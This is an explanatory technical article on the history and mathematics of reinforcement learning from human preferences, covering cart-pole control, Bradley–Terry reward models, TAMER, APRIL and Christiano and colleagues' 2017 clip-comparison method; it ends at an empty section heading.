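# Reinforcement learning from human preferences, from controlling machines to generating text

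## Dynamical systems, policies and comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human preferences trains a machine or a program on people's judgements of which of two behaviours is better. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a formula that gives each thing the system does a number, called a reward, and the system is adjusted by trial and error to make the total reward as large as possible. The preference-based kind replaces the formula with a statistical model that is fitted to many human judgements and calculates the rewards.

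Researchers developed the method on control problems, such as balancing poles and making simulated robots walk, and from 2019 they applied it to language models, which generate text. Its older name is "preference-based reinforcement learning". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces this approach to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011. The term "reinforcement learning from human feedback", or RLHF, came later and at first meant the same thing. Many researchers now also use it for learning from corrections, scores or remarks in plain language, though the best-known form of RLHF still uses comparisons.

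### A cart and a pole

The standard small example in control is the cart-pole problem, which Barto, Sutton and Anderson described in 1983. A cart runs along a track with a pole freely hinged on top, and a controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* documents a common software version. The *state* at any moment consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle, and the speed at which that angle is changing. An *action* is a push of fixed force to the left or right.

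The state has to include everything about the past that affects what happens next. The angle alone is not enough, because a pole leaning two degrees to the left needs a different push if it is falling than if it is swinging back up. With the velocities included, the current state and the action are enough to work out the next state, and a system with that property is a *dynamical system*. The rule that gives the next state is its *dynamics*. For the simulated cart, the dynamics come from textbook mechanics. A real cart is subject to slipping wheels and draughts, so its dynamics, which the designer often does not know, give probabilities for the next state instead of a single outcome.

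A *policy* is the rule that chooses an action in each state, usually by giving each action a probability. For example, when the pole leans left, the policy might push left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. The full sequence of states and actions in a run is a *trajectory*, a short stretch of it is a *segment*, and the number of steps in the run is the *horizon*. In Gymnasium's version, each of the four starting values is a random number between −0.05 and 0.05. The run stops when the pole tips past 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps.

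How likely is a particular trajectory? Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, writes the answer as a product:

$$\Pr(\tau)=\mu(s_0)\cdot\pi(a_0\mid s_0)\,p(s_1\mid s_0,a_0)\cdot\pi(a_1\mid s_1)\,p(s_2\mid s_1,a_1)\cdots\pi(a_{T-1}\mid s_{T-1})\,p(s_T\mid s_{T-1},a_{T-1})$$

Here $\tau$ is the trajectory and $T$ the horizon. The first factor, $\mu(s_0)$, is the probability of the starting state. Each step $t$ adds two more factors. $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy chooses action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ is the probability, under the dynamics, of the state that follows. If the dynamics are deterministic, every $p$ along a possible trajectory equals 1. From a given start, three pushes in a row towards the lean then have probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, and the same run with a wrong push in the middle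 has probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081. Training can change only $\pi$, because the starting-state distribution and the dynamics are fixed.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a run. Gymnasium's cart earns +1 for every step, so a run that lasts the full 500 steps has a return of 500. Often the designer makes later rewards count for less, by multiplying the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1:

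$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t$$

This is *discounting*. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37 of the same reward now, and a run at +1 per step is worth at most 100, even if the machine never stops. Discounting can also change which behaviour is best. Suppose the designer gives −1 when the pole falls and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, a fall at step 10 and a fall at step 400 both have a return of −1, so delaying the fall does not improve the return. With $\gamma=0.99$, the two returns are about −0.90 and −0.02.

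### Why the reward is hard to write

Keeping a pole up is unusually easy to learn because the controller is rewarded for as long as the pole stays up. The newsletter Interconnects contrasts this with swing-up, where the reward comes only once the pole has reached a certain region. A controller that pushes at random rarely gets the pole there, so it rarely receives a reward to learn from.

Designers deal with this by also rewarding progress, for instance by adding a small reward for the height of the pole's tip. This is called reward shaping. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that the extra terms reward behaviour that is only correlated with success. Their examples include agents that collect the intermediate rewards and never reach the goal, and agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. The same can happen with the cart-pole. Suppose an agent loses one point for every step on which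 the pole is not exactly upright, and the run ends when the pole falls. Balancing for 500 steps then loses almost 500 points, while letting the pole fall loses perhaps ten, so the best policy is to drop it at once.

A careful designer could fix those mistakes, but for many tasks it isn't clear what a correct formula would look like. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and nobody knows how to write "clean" in terms of pixels and joint angles. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) attributes the difficulty to the user having only an implicit understanding of the task.

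A person could instead show the machine what to do. Demonstrations work well when a person can perform the task, but a person cannot demonstrate a good gait for a robot with many joints and a body very unlike a human's. Kaufmann and colleagues add that a system trained on demonstrations struggles to outperform its demonstrator, and that people often demonstrate something other than what they want the machine to do.

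Few people could balance the pole by hand and fewer could write down a control law, but almost anyone can see which of two poles is still standing. Christiano and colleagues gave people just three sentences of guidance for comparing clips of a cart and pole. These said that the pole should point roughly upwards, that there would be many ties where it had fallen and many "can't tells" where it was off the screen, and that a pole in view and still up beats one that is out of sight. The learning algorithm has to find out how to achieve what people judge to be good.

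Leike and colleagues make this an explicit assumption: for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Their exception is yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer may take as much work as finding it, though they think the assumption holds if the user also asks for an explanation. The assumption is safe for balancing a pole but much less obviously so for writing a long technical report, since a judge may need hours to find the one step that fails.

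### From comparisons to scores

People could also give each clip a mark out of ten. Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons because they found it much easier for people to compare consistently than to score consistently, especially on continuous control tasks. But a reinforcement learning algorithm needs numbers, so something has to turn choices into scores. The usual tool is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which two statisticians published in 1952. Give each segment a score $R$, the sum of the rewards over its steps. The model assumes that a person prefers segment A to segment B with probability

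$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

If two segments have summed scores of 3 and 2, then $e^3\approx 20.1$ and $e^2\approx 7.4$, and 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4) ≈ 0.73, so people should choose the first segment in about 73 of 100 judgements. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of two gives 0.88 and a gap of five gives 0.99. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the difference between two players' points to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

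In training, the choices are known and the scores have to be estimated. A *reward model*, usually a neural network, gives every step a provisional reward. The formula turns the two segments' summed rewards into a predicted probability, and training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss on one comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. In the example, it is 0.31 if the rater picked the first segment and 1.31 if the rater picked the second. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap between the scores has size 0.27 for the first choice, which widens the gap, and 0.73 for the second, less expected choice, which narrows it. If raters split 73 to 27, the gradients cancel over all the comparisons and the gap stays at one.

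The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 103 and 102 also give 0.73, so comparisons cannot distinguish them from 3 and 2. Adding the same constant to the reward of every step therefore leaves all comparisons between segments of equal length unchanged. Christiano and colleagues shifted their learned rewards to an average of zero. This shift is harmless if all runs have the same length, because every run gains or loses the same amount.

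Adding the same constant to every reward can change which behavior is best if runs can end early. Suppose a reward model gives +1 to a step with the pole upright and 0 to a step with the pole leaning badly. If we subtract two from both, the model fits the comparisons exactly as well as before, but every step now earns −1 or −2, so the cart loses the fewest points by letting the pole fall quickly and end the run. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their tasks for a related reason. Ending a run when the robot falls reveals part of the goal even to a learner that sees no reward.

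Comparing segments of different lengths would reveal the constant, since it would add more to one side than to the other. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves more generally that the exact choice probabilities for all possible trajectory fragments would determine the reward completely, except on transitions that can never happen. This result depends on the raters making mistakes. A rater who always picked the higher return would choose 3 over 2 and 30 over 2 every time, so the choices would show only the order. The frequency of errors indicates the size of the gap. The theorem therefore requires errors that follow the assumed formula, and real raters' errors follow it only roughly, since they sometimes press the wrong key on an obvious pair.

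### Improving the policy and limiting its drift

Once there is a reward, the learning algorithm runs the policy, scores what happened and makes the actions in well-scored runs likelier. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of teaching material on policy optimisation, derives the rule, the *policy gradient*:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,R(\tau)\right]$$

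$J$ is the expected return, $R(\tau)$ is the return of one run, and $\theta$ is the policy's set of adjustable numbers. Each term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the direction in which to move those numbers to make action $a_t$ more likely. The run's return multiplies this term, so an action from a run with a return of 400 is weighted twenty times as heavily as one from a run with a return of 20. In practice, programmers count only the rewards that came after the action, and subtract an average return so that actions from poor runs become less likely.

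Taking the logarithm turns the trajectory formula into a sum. The terms for the starting state and the physics do not contain $\theta$, so their gradients are zero and the dynamics drop out. The learner therefore doesn't need to know the mechanics of the cart, but it must be able to run the cart again after each update, because the rule holds only for runs of the current policy.

A reward model is an estimate, and a policy that moves a long way to please it may end up where the estimate is poor. Designers therefore often keep the policy near a *reference policy*, the one from which training starts. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, measures how far apart the two are in a given state:

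$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}$$

If the reference policy pushes left and right equally often and the trained policy does so with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.37. It is zero when the two policies agree. Swapping them gives 0.51, so unlike a distance, the divergence depends on the order of the policies. It is infinite if the trained policy can take an action that the reference policy never takes. Over a whole run, the start and the dynamics are the same for both policies, so they cancel in the ratio. The divergence is then the sum of the per-step divergences, averaged over runs of the trained policy.

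The *KL penalty* subtracts this quantity, times a constant $\beta$, from the reward. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point. A cart controller that starts out pushing at random has little worth preserving, but Lambert ties the penalty in RLHF to starting from a model that already has many abilities.

### Text, one token at a time

That model is a language model, and it fits the definition of a policy. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The program draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until it draws a token that marks the end. Generation of this sort is *autoregressive*: each output becomes part of the next input. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens,

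$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer already written. If the prompt is "The pole fell to the", the model might give "left" a probability of 0.6 and then a full stop a probability of 0.5, which makes 0.3 for the two together.

McGill University's *Lecture 5* (2026) lists dialogue next to chess as a reinforcement learning problem, with the conversation so far as the state and the next word or sentence as the action. Under that description, a finished answer is a trajectory, and a reader comparing two answers is doing the same job as a rater comparing two clips of a cart. Lambert instead describes the usual practice as treating the whole answer as one action, with no next state and a horizon of one step. Both descriptions fit the same program, but they suggest different answers about how similar writing text is to controlling a machine.

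## Controllers learned from human judgements before deep learning (2008–2016)

Researchers in control had to choose between scoring single actions and whole runs long before the method reached text. The methods of 2008 to 2016 mostly used small models and differ mainly in what a person has to judge. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) sorts comparisons into those between two actions in the same state, between two states, and between two trajectories. Comparing trajectories is easiest for the person, who only has to look at what happened, but the algorithm must then work out which steps led to the preference, which is known as the *credit assignment* problem. Comparing two actions requires the person to foresee where each one leads, but the algorithm then only has to take the preferred one.

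### Approval of single actions

TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", relies entirely on a human trainer to consider the long-term effects of a program's actions. Knox and Stone proposed the framework in *TAMER* (2008) and tested it in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009) with people who watched a program act and pressed one key to approve and another to disapprove. Each keypress rates what the program did rather than comparing it with an alternative, but Wirth and colleagues note that these ratings imply comparisons, since whatever the trainer approved of ranks above whatever the trainer disapproved of.

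The program keeps an estimate of the approval that each action would receive in the current state. In both of Knox and Stone's tests, the estimate was a weighted sum $w\cdot f$, where $f$ is a list of features, numbers that the programmer chose to describe the state and the action. At every time step the program checks for a key press. If there was one, with value $h$, the program corrects the weights that produced its last prediction:

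$$w\leftarrow w+\alpha\,(h-w\cdot f)\,f$$

Suppose the only feature has value 1, the prediction was 0.2, the trainer approved with $h=1$, and the step size $\alpha$ is 0.1. The error is 0.8, so the weight rises by 0.08. If the trainer presses no key, the weights don't change, because the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied. The program then takes the action with the highest predicted approval. It never experiments at random, and Knox and Stone found that it rarely needs to, because disapproval lowers a bad action's predicted approval until another action ranks higher.

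When the program acts several times a second, a person's key press comes too late to refer to the latest action. In Knox and Stone's fast task, Mountain Car, the program acted about every 150 milliseconds. They assumed that a press referred to something 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier, with every moment in that window equally likely. If the press comes at the end of a step, that step gets no credit, the step before it gets a quarter, and the two before that get three eighths each. The program averages the features of these steps, weighted by their shares of the credit, and applies the correction to that average.

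The slow task was Tetris, where each action places one piece and the trainer has time to judge each placement. Nine people trained programs to play, with about ten minutes for practice and fifteen for the real session. By the third game, their programs cleared an average of 66 lines. One self-taught program cleared 5 lines by its third game and peaked at 50 after 120 games. Other self-taught programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines but learned nothing in their first 500 games.

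In Mountain Car, a car in a valley has too weak an engine to drive straight up the hill, so it has to rock back and forth to gather speed. The cars trained by nineteen people did better on average for the first five episodes than an ordinary reinforcement learning program tuned for good results over twenty. After that, the ordinary program did about as well. The four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen, or marginally better. Knox and Stone count games and episodes, which shows how little experience the program needed, but they don't count key presses, so their results don't measure how much work the trainers did.

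### Why TAMER ignores future reward

TAMER considers only the approval it predicts for the next action, rather than the total reward over a run. This is equivalent to setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0. Each choice becomes a *contextual bandit*, a problem with one situation, one action, one reward and no later states. Knox and Stone argue that the trainer has already considered the later consequences of the car's actions. For example, reversing up the opposite slope moves the car away from its goal, but a trainer who knows that it needs the run-up will approve.

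Adding up future approval would count those consequences twice. Suppose, for example, that the goal is ten pushes away and the trainer gives +1 for each sensible push. With $\gamma=0.99$, the approvals on the way to the goal add up to about 9.6, and then the run ends. The model's prediction depends only on the current state and action, so it doesn't fall when the car repeats the same swings. If the car can keep rocking through states where the model predicts approval, the discounted sum approaches 100, and an algorithm that maximised this sum would learn to keep rocking instead of reaching the goal.

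Thomaz and Breazeal had built a program that did add up future approval, maximising the discounted total of the trainer's signals and a programmed reward in a virtual kitchen. According to Wirth and colleagues, Thomaz and Breazeal's 2006 study and a 2012 study by Knox and Stone both found that feedback about immediate reward is hard to use, and that people should judge the expected long-term return instead. TAMER already interprets key presses this way. But both studies combined human feedback with a programmed reward, so they are only indirect evidence about a program that learns from human feedback alone.

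With no programmed reward, the trainer alone decides what counts as correct behaviour. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback*, list this as a benefit alongside faster learning. It also limits the program to learning what the trainer can foresee. Knox and Stone left open what to do when the trainer can't see the behaviour or when its results come late. They also suspected that people raise their standards as the program improves, in which case the same key press means different things at the start and end of training.

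### Ranking the actions in a state

In *preference-based policy iteration*, which Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues introduced in 2011, the judge compares completed runs and so doesn't have to predict how an action will turn out. The algorithm puts the system in a random state, tries one of the available actions, then follows the current policy for the rest of the run. It does this several times for every action because the dynamics may be random. Each of the judge's verdicts on a run counts for or against the action that began it.

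After many such states, the algorithm has enough examples to train a classifier for each pair of actions, so four actions need six classifiers. Each classifier predicts which of its two actions is better in a given state. The improved policy takes the action that wins most of these comparisons, and the procedure then repeats with that policy. Repeating it matters because the judgement of an action also depends on what the policy did afterwards, so a good first move can look bad if the current policy follows it with bad ones.

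One of the test tasks was a simulated cancer treatment with four possible drug doses and six monthly decisions. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, used a version with any dose $a$ between 0 and 1 and twelve months. Leaving out the random noise, the tumour size $x$ and the toxicity $y$ change as follows:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+0.15\max(y_t,y_0)-1.2\,(a_t-0.5)$$
$$y_{t+1}=y_t+0.1\max(x_t,x_0)+1.2\,(a_t-0.5)$$

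The dose term disappears from the first equation once the tumour is gone. Treatment starts with tumour size $x_0=1.3$ and toxicity $y_0=0$. After a month on the full dose, tumour size is 0.7 and toxicity is 0.73. After a month on half the dose, they are 1.3 and 0.13. Both pairs add up to 1.43, so a judge who goes by the total has no reason to prefer either dose. After a second month, whatever the second dose, the total is 1.67 if treatment began with the full dose and 1.58 if it began with the half dose. The half dose was therefore the better first choice, but the judge has to see what follows an action to rank it.

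Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli point out in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* that the method relied on a known reward function and involved no interaction with an expert. A person would have found the judging tiring, since four doses with ten runs each already make forty runs for a single state. According to Akrour and colleagues, the method's developers argued that it was more flexible and robust than a classifier that only separates the best action from the others.

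Comparing states requires the same foresight, but expert judgements of chess positions already exist in large numbers. Annotators mark positions with symbols for a slight or decisive advantage, and Wirth and Fürnkranz turned these marks into comparisons to train a chess program. Its learned evaluation came close to a good hand-written one, but the best result took 2.12 million comparisons to set the weights of just 15 features.

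### Whole runs, and which one to show next

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag published a method in 2011 with swarms of small robots in mind. The designer of a swarm knows what the group should achieve but not what reward each robot should receive. In their method, the robot performs a run and a person says whether it was better than the best run so far. The robot then updates its estimate of the person's preferences and searches for a promising new policy to demonstrate.

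To estimate those preferences, the program groups similar sensor and motor readings into clusters and describes each run by the share of time spent in each cluster. A robot that spent 60 per cent of its run driving straight, 30 per cent turning and 10 per cent against a wall would have the description $u=(0.6,0.3,0.1)$. This is a rough form of what later theorists call an *occupancy measure*, a record of how often a policy visits each state and action. Nobody has to choose the features by hand, but the description omits the order of events.

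The score of a run is the weighted sum $w\cdot u$. A *support vector machine*, a standard method for fitting a dividing line, keeps the weights small while penalizing each comparison in which the preferred run leads by less than one point. Once the lead reaches one point, that comparison stops pushing the scores apart, whereas under the Bradley–Terry model even a correctly predicted comparison always pushes them slightly further apart.

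The scores apply to the robot's behaviour, while the search for a better policy is over the weights of a neural network. Akrour and colleagues kept the two separate because a tiny change in one weight can make the robot turn left at an obstacle instead of right and end up somewhere else entirely. In their earlier experiments, scores fitted directly to the weights had worked badly.

The 2011 method picked the next run by a rule of thumb that added the estimated score to a bonus for being different from earlier runs. APRIL, short for "Active Preference-learning based Reinforcement Learning", replaced it with the *expected utility of selection*:

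$$\mathrm{EUS}(u)=\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\max(w\cdot u,\;w\cdot u^{*})\big]$$

Here $u^{*}$ is the best run so far, and the average is over all weights $w$ that agree with the person's answers. The formula takes the maximum because the person will keep the better of the two runs.

Suppose two sets of weights still fit the answers and are equally likely. The best run so far scores 5 under both. Candidate C scores 6 under both, and candidate D scores 9 under one and 0 under the other. D averages only 4.5, so a program that chose the highest average would show C. But if D turns out to be bad, the person can keep the old run, which scores 5. D's expected utility of selection is therefore (9 + 5) / 2 = 7, against 6 for C, so APRIL shows D. The person's answer will also reveal which set of weights is right, which an answer about C could not do because C beats the old run under both.

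Real problems have infinitely many possible weights, so APRIL uses an approximation. It fits the support vector machine once as if the person had preferred the new run and once as if they had preferred the old one, then weights each outcome by how easily that answer fits with the earlier ones. Akrour and colleagues tested the approximation on artificial problems with 10 to 100 dimensions. Its results were close to those from averaging over 10,000 sampled weights, but it became less accurate as the number of dimensions grew.

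Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on Mountain Car and the cancer task against a method that learned from an expert's demonstration. That method found the best policy after about seven rounds on Mountain Car and in the second round on the cancer task. APRIL matched it after 15 rounds on both tasks, with one comparison per round and no demonstration. A formula made the comparisons in place of a human judge. On Mountain Car, for instance, it chose the car that reached the top sooner. The formula never made a mistake, so a human judge would need at least 15 rounds. They left the effect of wrong answers to later work.

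*Programming by Feedback*, their 2014 follow-up with Souplet, modelled such errors. Wirth and colleagues give the formula. The chance of a correct answer rises linearly from one half, when two scores are equal, to certainty, when the gap between them reaches a threshold. The threshold is unknown, so the program averages over all values up to a maximum. If the maximum is 1, a gap of 0.1 gives a 67 per cent chance of a correct answer, a gap of 0.5 gives 92 per cent, and any gap above 1 gives certainty. The model therefore allows for mistakes on close comparisons, but not for accidental ones, such as pressing the wrong key, when the gap is large.

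*Programming by Feedback* kept the expected utility of selection from APRIL, but completed the search for the best run before each question instead of stopping early. This requires few comparisons but many trial runs. A variant learned from a large stock of recorded runs instead of making new ones, which Wirth and colleagues consider unrealistic in many settings. The 2014 paper also introduced a small grid world that is easy for ordinary reinforcement learning but hard for learning from comparisons, because the true rewards of some states are almost the same.

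### Short clips from the same starting state

Wilson and colleagues objected that Akrour's method requires the person to watch runs long enough to show how often the policy visits each state. They asked for comparisons of short clips instead. The clips lasted ten steps in Mountain Car and 300 in a bicycle simulator, where the time steps were so fine that 300 of them covered a few seconds of riding. Both clips in a comparison start in the same state, so any difference between them comes from the policies and chance.

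Their method learns no reward at all. They assume that the judge has a target policy in mind and prefers the clip that is closer to what that policy would have done. The distance between two clips is the sum, over all steps, of the differences between their states and between their actions. If $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the expected distances of the two clips from the target policy's behaviour, the judge prefers clip A with probability

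$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d_B-d_A}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ sets how often the judge errs. With $\sigma=1$ and distances of 2 and 3, the judge prefers the closer clip with probability 0.84.

The algorithm starts with a broad probability distribution over possible target policies and updates it by Bayes' rule after every answer. Because it cannot calculate the new distribution exactly, the algorithm samples policies from it and, at the end, returns the most probable policy in the sample.

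Wilson and colleagues proposed two ways of choosing a question. In *query by disagreement*, the program draws a starting state and two policies from the current distribution, simulates both, and asks about them if their clips differ enough. In *expected belief change*, it prepares many candidate pairs, calculates how much each possible answer would shift the distribution, and asks about the pair with the largest expected shift. The second method takes about ten times as long to compute. Its choice doesn't depend on how good the clips are, whereas APRIL would skip a very informative question if neither run was likely to be good.

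The method learned all four simulated tasks on which Wilson and colleagues tested it: Mountain Car, the cart-pole, the bicycle, and the acrobot, a two-link robot that has to swing itself up into a handstand. On Mountain Car, 50 questions chosen by expected belief change worked as well as more than 500 random ones, because random pairs of policies often behaved almost identically. On the acrobot, 25 random questions were enough, so choosing them carefully could improve little. Careful selection also made little difference on the bicycle. From most positions the bicycle falls whatever the rider does, so they only started clips close to balance, where good and bad riding are easy to tell apart.

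The judge was again a program, with a hand-designed target policy, and it chose between clips by the same formula that the learner assumed. The experiments therefore show that the inference works when its assumptions are true, but they give little evidence about how it would work with people. A person might be equally happy with a car that first backs up the left slope and one that first drives up the right, but the distance formula would count one of them as wrong.

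In 2013, Busa-Fekete and colleagues avoided the distance formula by ranking whole policies by how often their runs won comparisons. Their method could not reuse earlier comparisons, so it needed new ones for each new pair of policies.

### What remained difficult

Wirth and colleagues reported that learning an optimal policy on the standard small tasks typically took 5 to 40 comparisons. Almost all of those comparisons came from simulated judges that looked up the true return. Beyond control tasks, Sugiyama and colleagues had learned from ratings of dialogue in 2012.

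A few robot studies did use human feedback. Kupcsik and colleagues (2015) trained a real arm with seven joints to hand a bottle to someone who was sitting, walking or running, and the results levelled off after 80 policy updates. Wirth and colleagues could not establish how many comparisons the training took. Jain and colleagues had users re-rank sets of five simulated arm movements in 35 household tasks, such as carrying a knife near a person. After 20 rounds of feedback, the learned ranking agreed well with an expert's scores.

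These successes relied on keeping the problem small. Wilson's policies had between 12 and 100 adjustable numbers, and Wirth and colleagues put the usual limit for direct search over policies at about a hundred. Jain's method, the chess program and TAMER all needed features that a programmer had defined in advance. APRIL built its own features, but only by reducing a run to the shares of time spent in different states. The field's most serious problem, according to Wirth and colleagues' survey, was that a method needed either well-chosen features or a very large number of comparisons. Choosing good features takes expert knowledge, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

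Another drawback of comparing full runs was that each comparison gave only one bit of information about hundreds of steps. Wirth and Fürnkranz tried to get more information from each comparison by assuming that every step contributed equally to the verdict. This reduced the number of comparisons, but the assumption is false in many tasks. A car that stalls at the crucial moment, for example, may have driven well until then. The survey leans towards learning a reward for each step, because standard reinforcement learning algorithms can then improve the policy. Such a reward also does not depend on the system's dynamics, so it is easier to transfer to another system.

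The need for chosen starting states was harder to avoid. Policy iteration and Wilson's method both require a simulator that can start from any chosen state. An engineer cannot return a real walking robot to the same mid-stride position and joint speeds for each comparison. Yet if one clip starts with the pole upright and the other with the pole already falling, the person may be judging the start instead of the policy. Wirth and colleagues suggested correcting for how good each starting state was, but wrote in 2017 that they knew of no algorithm that could handle different starts. Christiano and colleagues were already collecting comparisons of clips with different starts that year.

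## Deep reinforcement learning from comparisons of short clips (2017–2018)

Christiano and colleagues could compare clips with different starts because they used the comparisons to train a score for situations and actions, rather than to judge policies. If a rater prefers a clip because its pole starts upright, that is good evidence that an upright pole should score higher than a falling one, even though it is no evidence about which policy is better. For video games, they gave raters written instructions to judge only what happened in the clip and to ignore how the player had reached its position, including how many lives it had left.

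Choosing the state in which each clip started would have been impractical for these harder tasks anyway. The simulated robots had up to dozens of degrees of freedom (independent ways to move), and a robot usually can't reach a random combination of positions and speeds. The other tasks were games for the Atari, an early home console, where the learner received only the screen image. Neural networks served as both the policy and the reward model, so no programmer defined features for these tasks. People made about a hundred times as many comparisons as in Akrour's experiments but spent less than ten times as much time, because they watched clips of one or two seconds instead of whole runs.

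### Acting, labelling and fitting at the same time

The method consists of three processes. The first runs the policy and improves it by reinforcement learning, using the current reward model's scores as rewards. The second shows a person pairs of clips from those runs to compare. The third fits the reward model to the comparisons and passes the updated model to the first. The processes run asynchronously, so the policy keeps training while the person compares clips.

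As a result, the reward for the same action can change during training. Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient methods because these had worked with changing rewards before. For the games they used advantage actor-critic, which weights each action by its estimated *advantage*, or how much better it is than the policy's average action in that state. For the robots they used trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far a single update can move the policy. They also added a small bonus for keeping the action probabilities spread out, because a policy that settled on one behaviour too early might never try behaviour that a later version of the reward model would score highly.

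The person answers more questions at the beginning than later on. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from a random policy before training began. After $T$ steps of training, the rate of new questions was proportional to

$$\frac{2\times 10^6}{T+2\times 10^6}$$

The labeling rate fell to half its starting value after two million steps and to a quarter after six million. The early labels give the policy an initial goal, and the later ones cover situations that only a better policy reaches.

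### Fitting the reward model

The rater can choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The program discards pairs marked "can't tell". For the rest it records a label $\mu$, which gives a weight of 1 to the preferred clip, or a half to each clip in a tie. The reward model $\hat r$ gives a score to each step, based on the observation $o_t$ (what the learner receives about the state) and the action $a_t$. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the summed scores of clips $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ into a predicted probability $\hat P$ that a person prefers the first. Training minimises the usual loss, with the label supplying the weights:

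$$\text{loss}(\hat r)=-\sum\Big(\mu(1)\ln\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]+\mu(2)\ln\hat P[\sigma^2\succ\sigma^1]\Big)$$

For a tie, this loss is smallest when the two clips have equal scores.

Christiano and colleagues changed the formula to allow for slips. They assumed that in 10 per cent of cases the rater answers at random, however obvious the pair. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, write the adjusted probability as

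$$\hat P_e=0.9\,\hat P+0.05$$

A score difference of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 under the plain formula and 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.05 = 0.84 with the allowance. With the allowance, the probability never exceeds 0.95, however large the difference. Suppose the scores differ by 10 and the rater presses the wrong key. Under the plain formula, the loss is about 10 and the gradient is close to its maximum size of 1, so this one mistake has a large effect on the model. With the allowance, the loss is 3.0 and the gradient is less than 0.001. However, a correct answer also has almost no effect when the model scores the wrong clip much higher, so it helps to keep the scores from growing too far apart.

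A neural network trained on only a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons can memorise them. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained three networks, each on its own random sample of the comparisons, and averaged their normalised scores. For each network, they held back about 37 per cent of the data for testing. They adjusted a penalty on large weights to keep the loss on this held-back data between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

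### How credit spreads over a clip

A single comparison cannot show which step of a clip mattered. The gradient is the same for every step's score in the preferred clip, so training raises those scores equally and lowers the scores in the other clip by the same amount. The model can learn to distinguish steps only from comparisons that combine them differently.

In Pong, a table-tennis game, a player scores by getting the ball past the opponent. Suppose the reward model has just two adjustable scores, one for hitting the ball and one for winning a point, and both start at zero. In the first comparison, the rater prefers a clip with a hit followed by a point to a clip with neither. Ignoring the allowance for random answers, the gradient is 0.5 for both scores, so a step size of 1 raises each to 0.5. In the next comparison, one clip has a hit but no point and the other has neither. A rater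 who cares only about points calls this a tie. The model had given the clip with the hit a 0.62 probability of being preferred, so training lowers the score for a hit by 0.12, to 0.38. Many such ties would bring that score down to zero, but with limited data the model still gives some reward for a hit.

This misplaced credit can make learning easier. The programmed reward arrives only when the ball passes the opponent, so the learner has to work out which earlier movement led to it. The learned reward arrives earlier, at the hit. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this explains why, surprisingly, a policy trained on 1,400 comparisons did slightly better on the robot tasks than one trained on the true reward. They argue that their reward model gives positive rewards to whatever usually comes before a high reward. The conference version of their paper adds two other possible explanations,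 the relative scale of the rewards and the bonus for spread-out actions.

Rahtz independently reproduced parts of the work and published the code as *learning from human preferences*. In Pong, his reward model seemed to give a small positive reward each time the player hit the ball, although the labels depended only on the game's own rewards. That fits the explanation, but Rahtz based this observation on a graph and did not test whether the extra reward sped up learning.

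The formula also does not account for the order of events within a clip, since a sum is the same in any order. Christiano and colleagues considered discounting later steps but chose not to. Other researchers have since questioned the sum and proposed that people instead judge a clip by its regret, which is how far its actions fall short of the best available ones.

### Asking where the networks disagree

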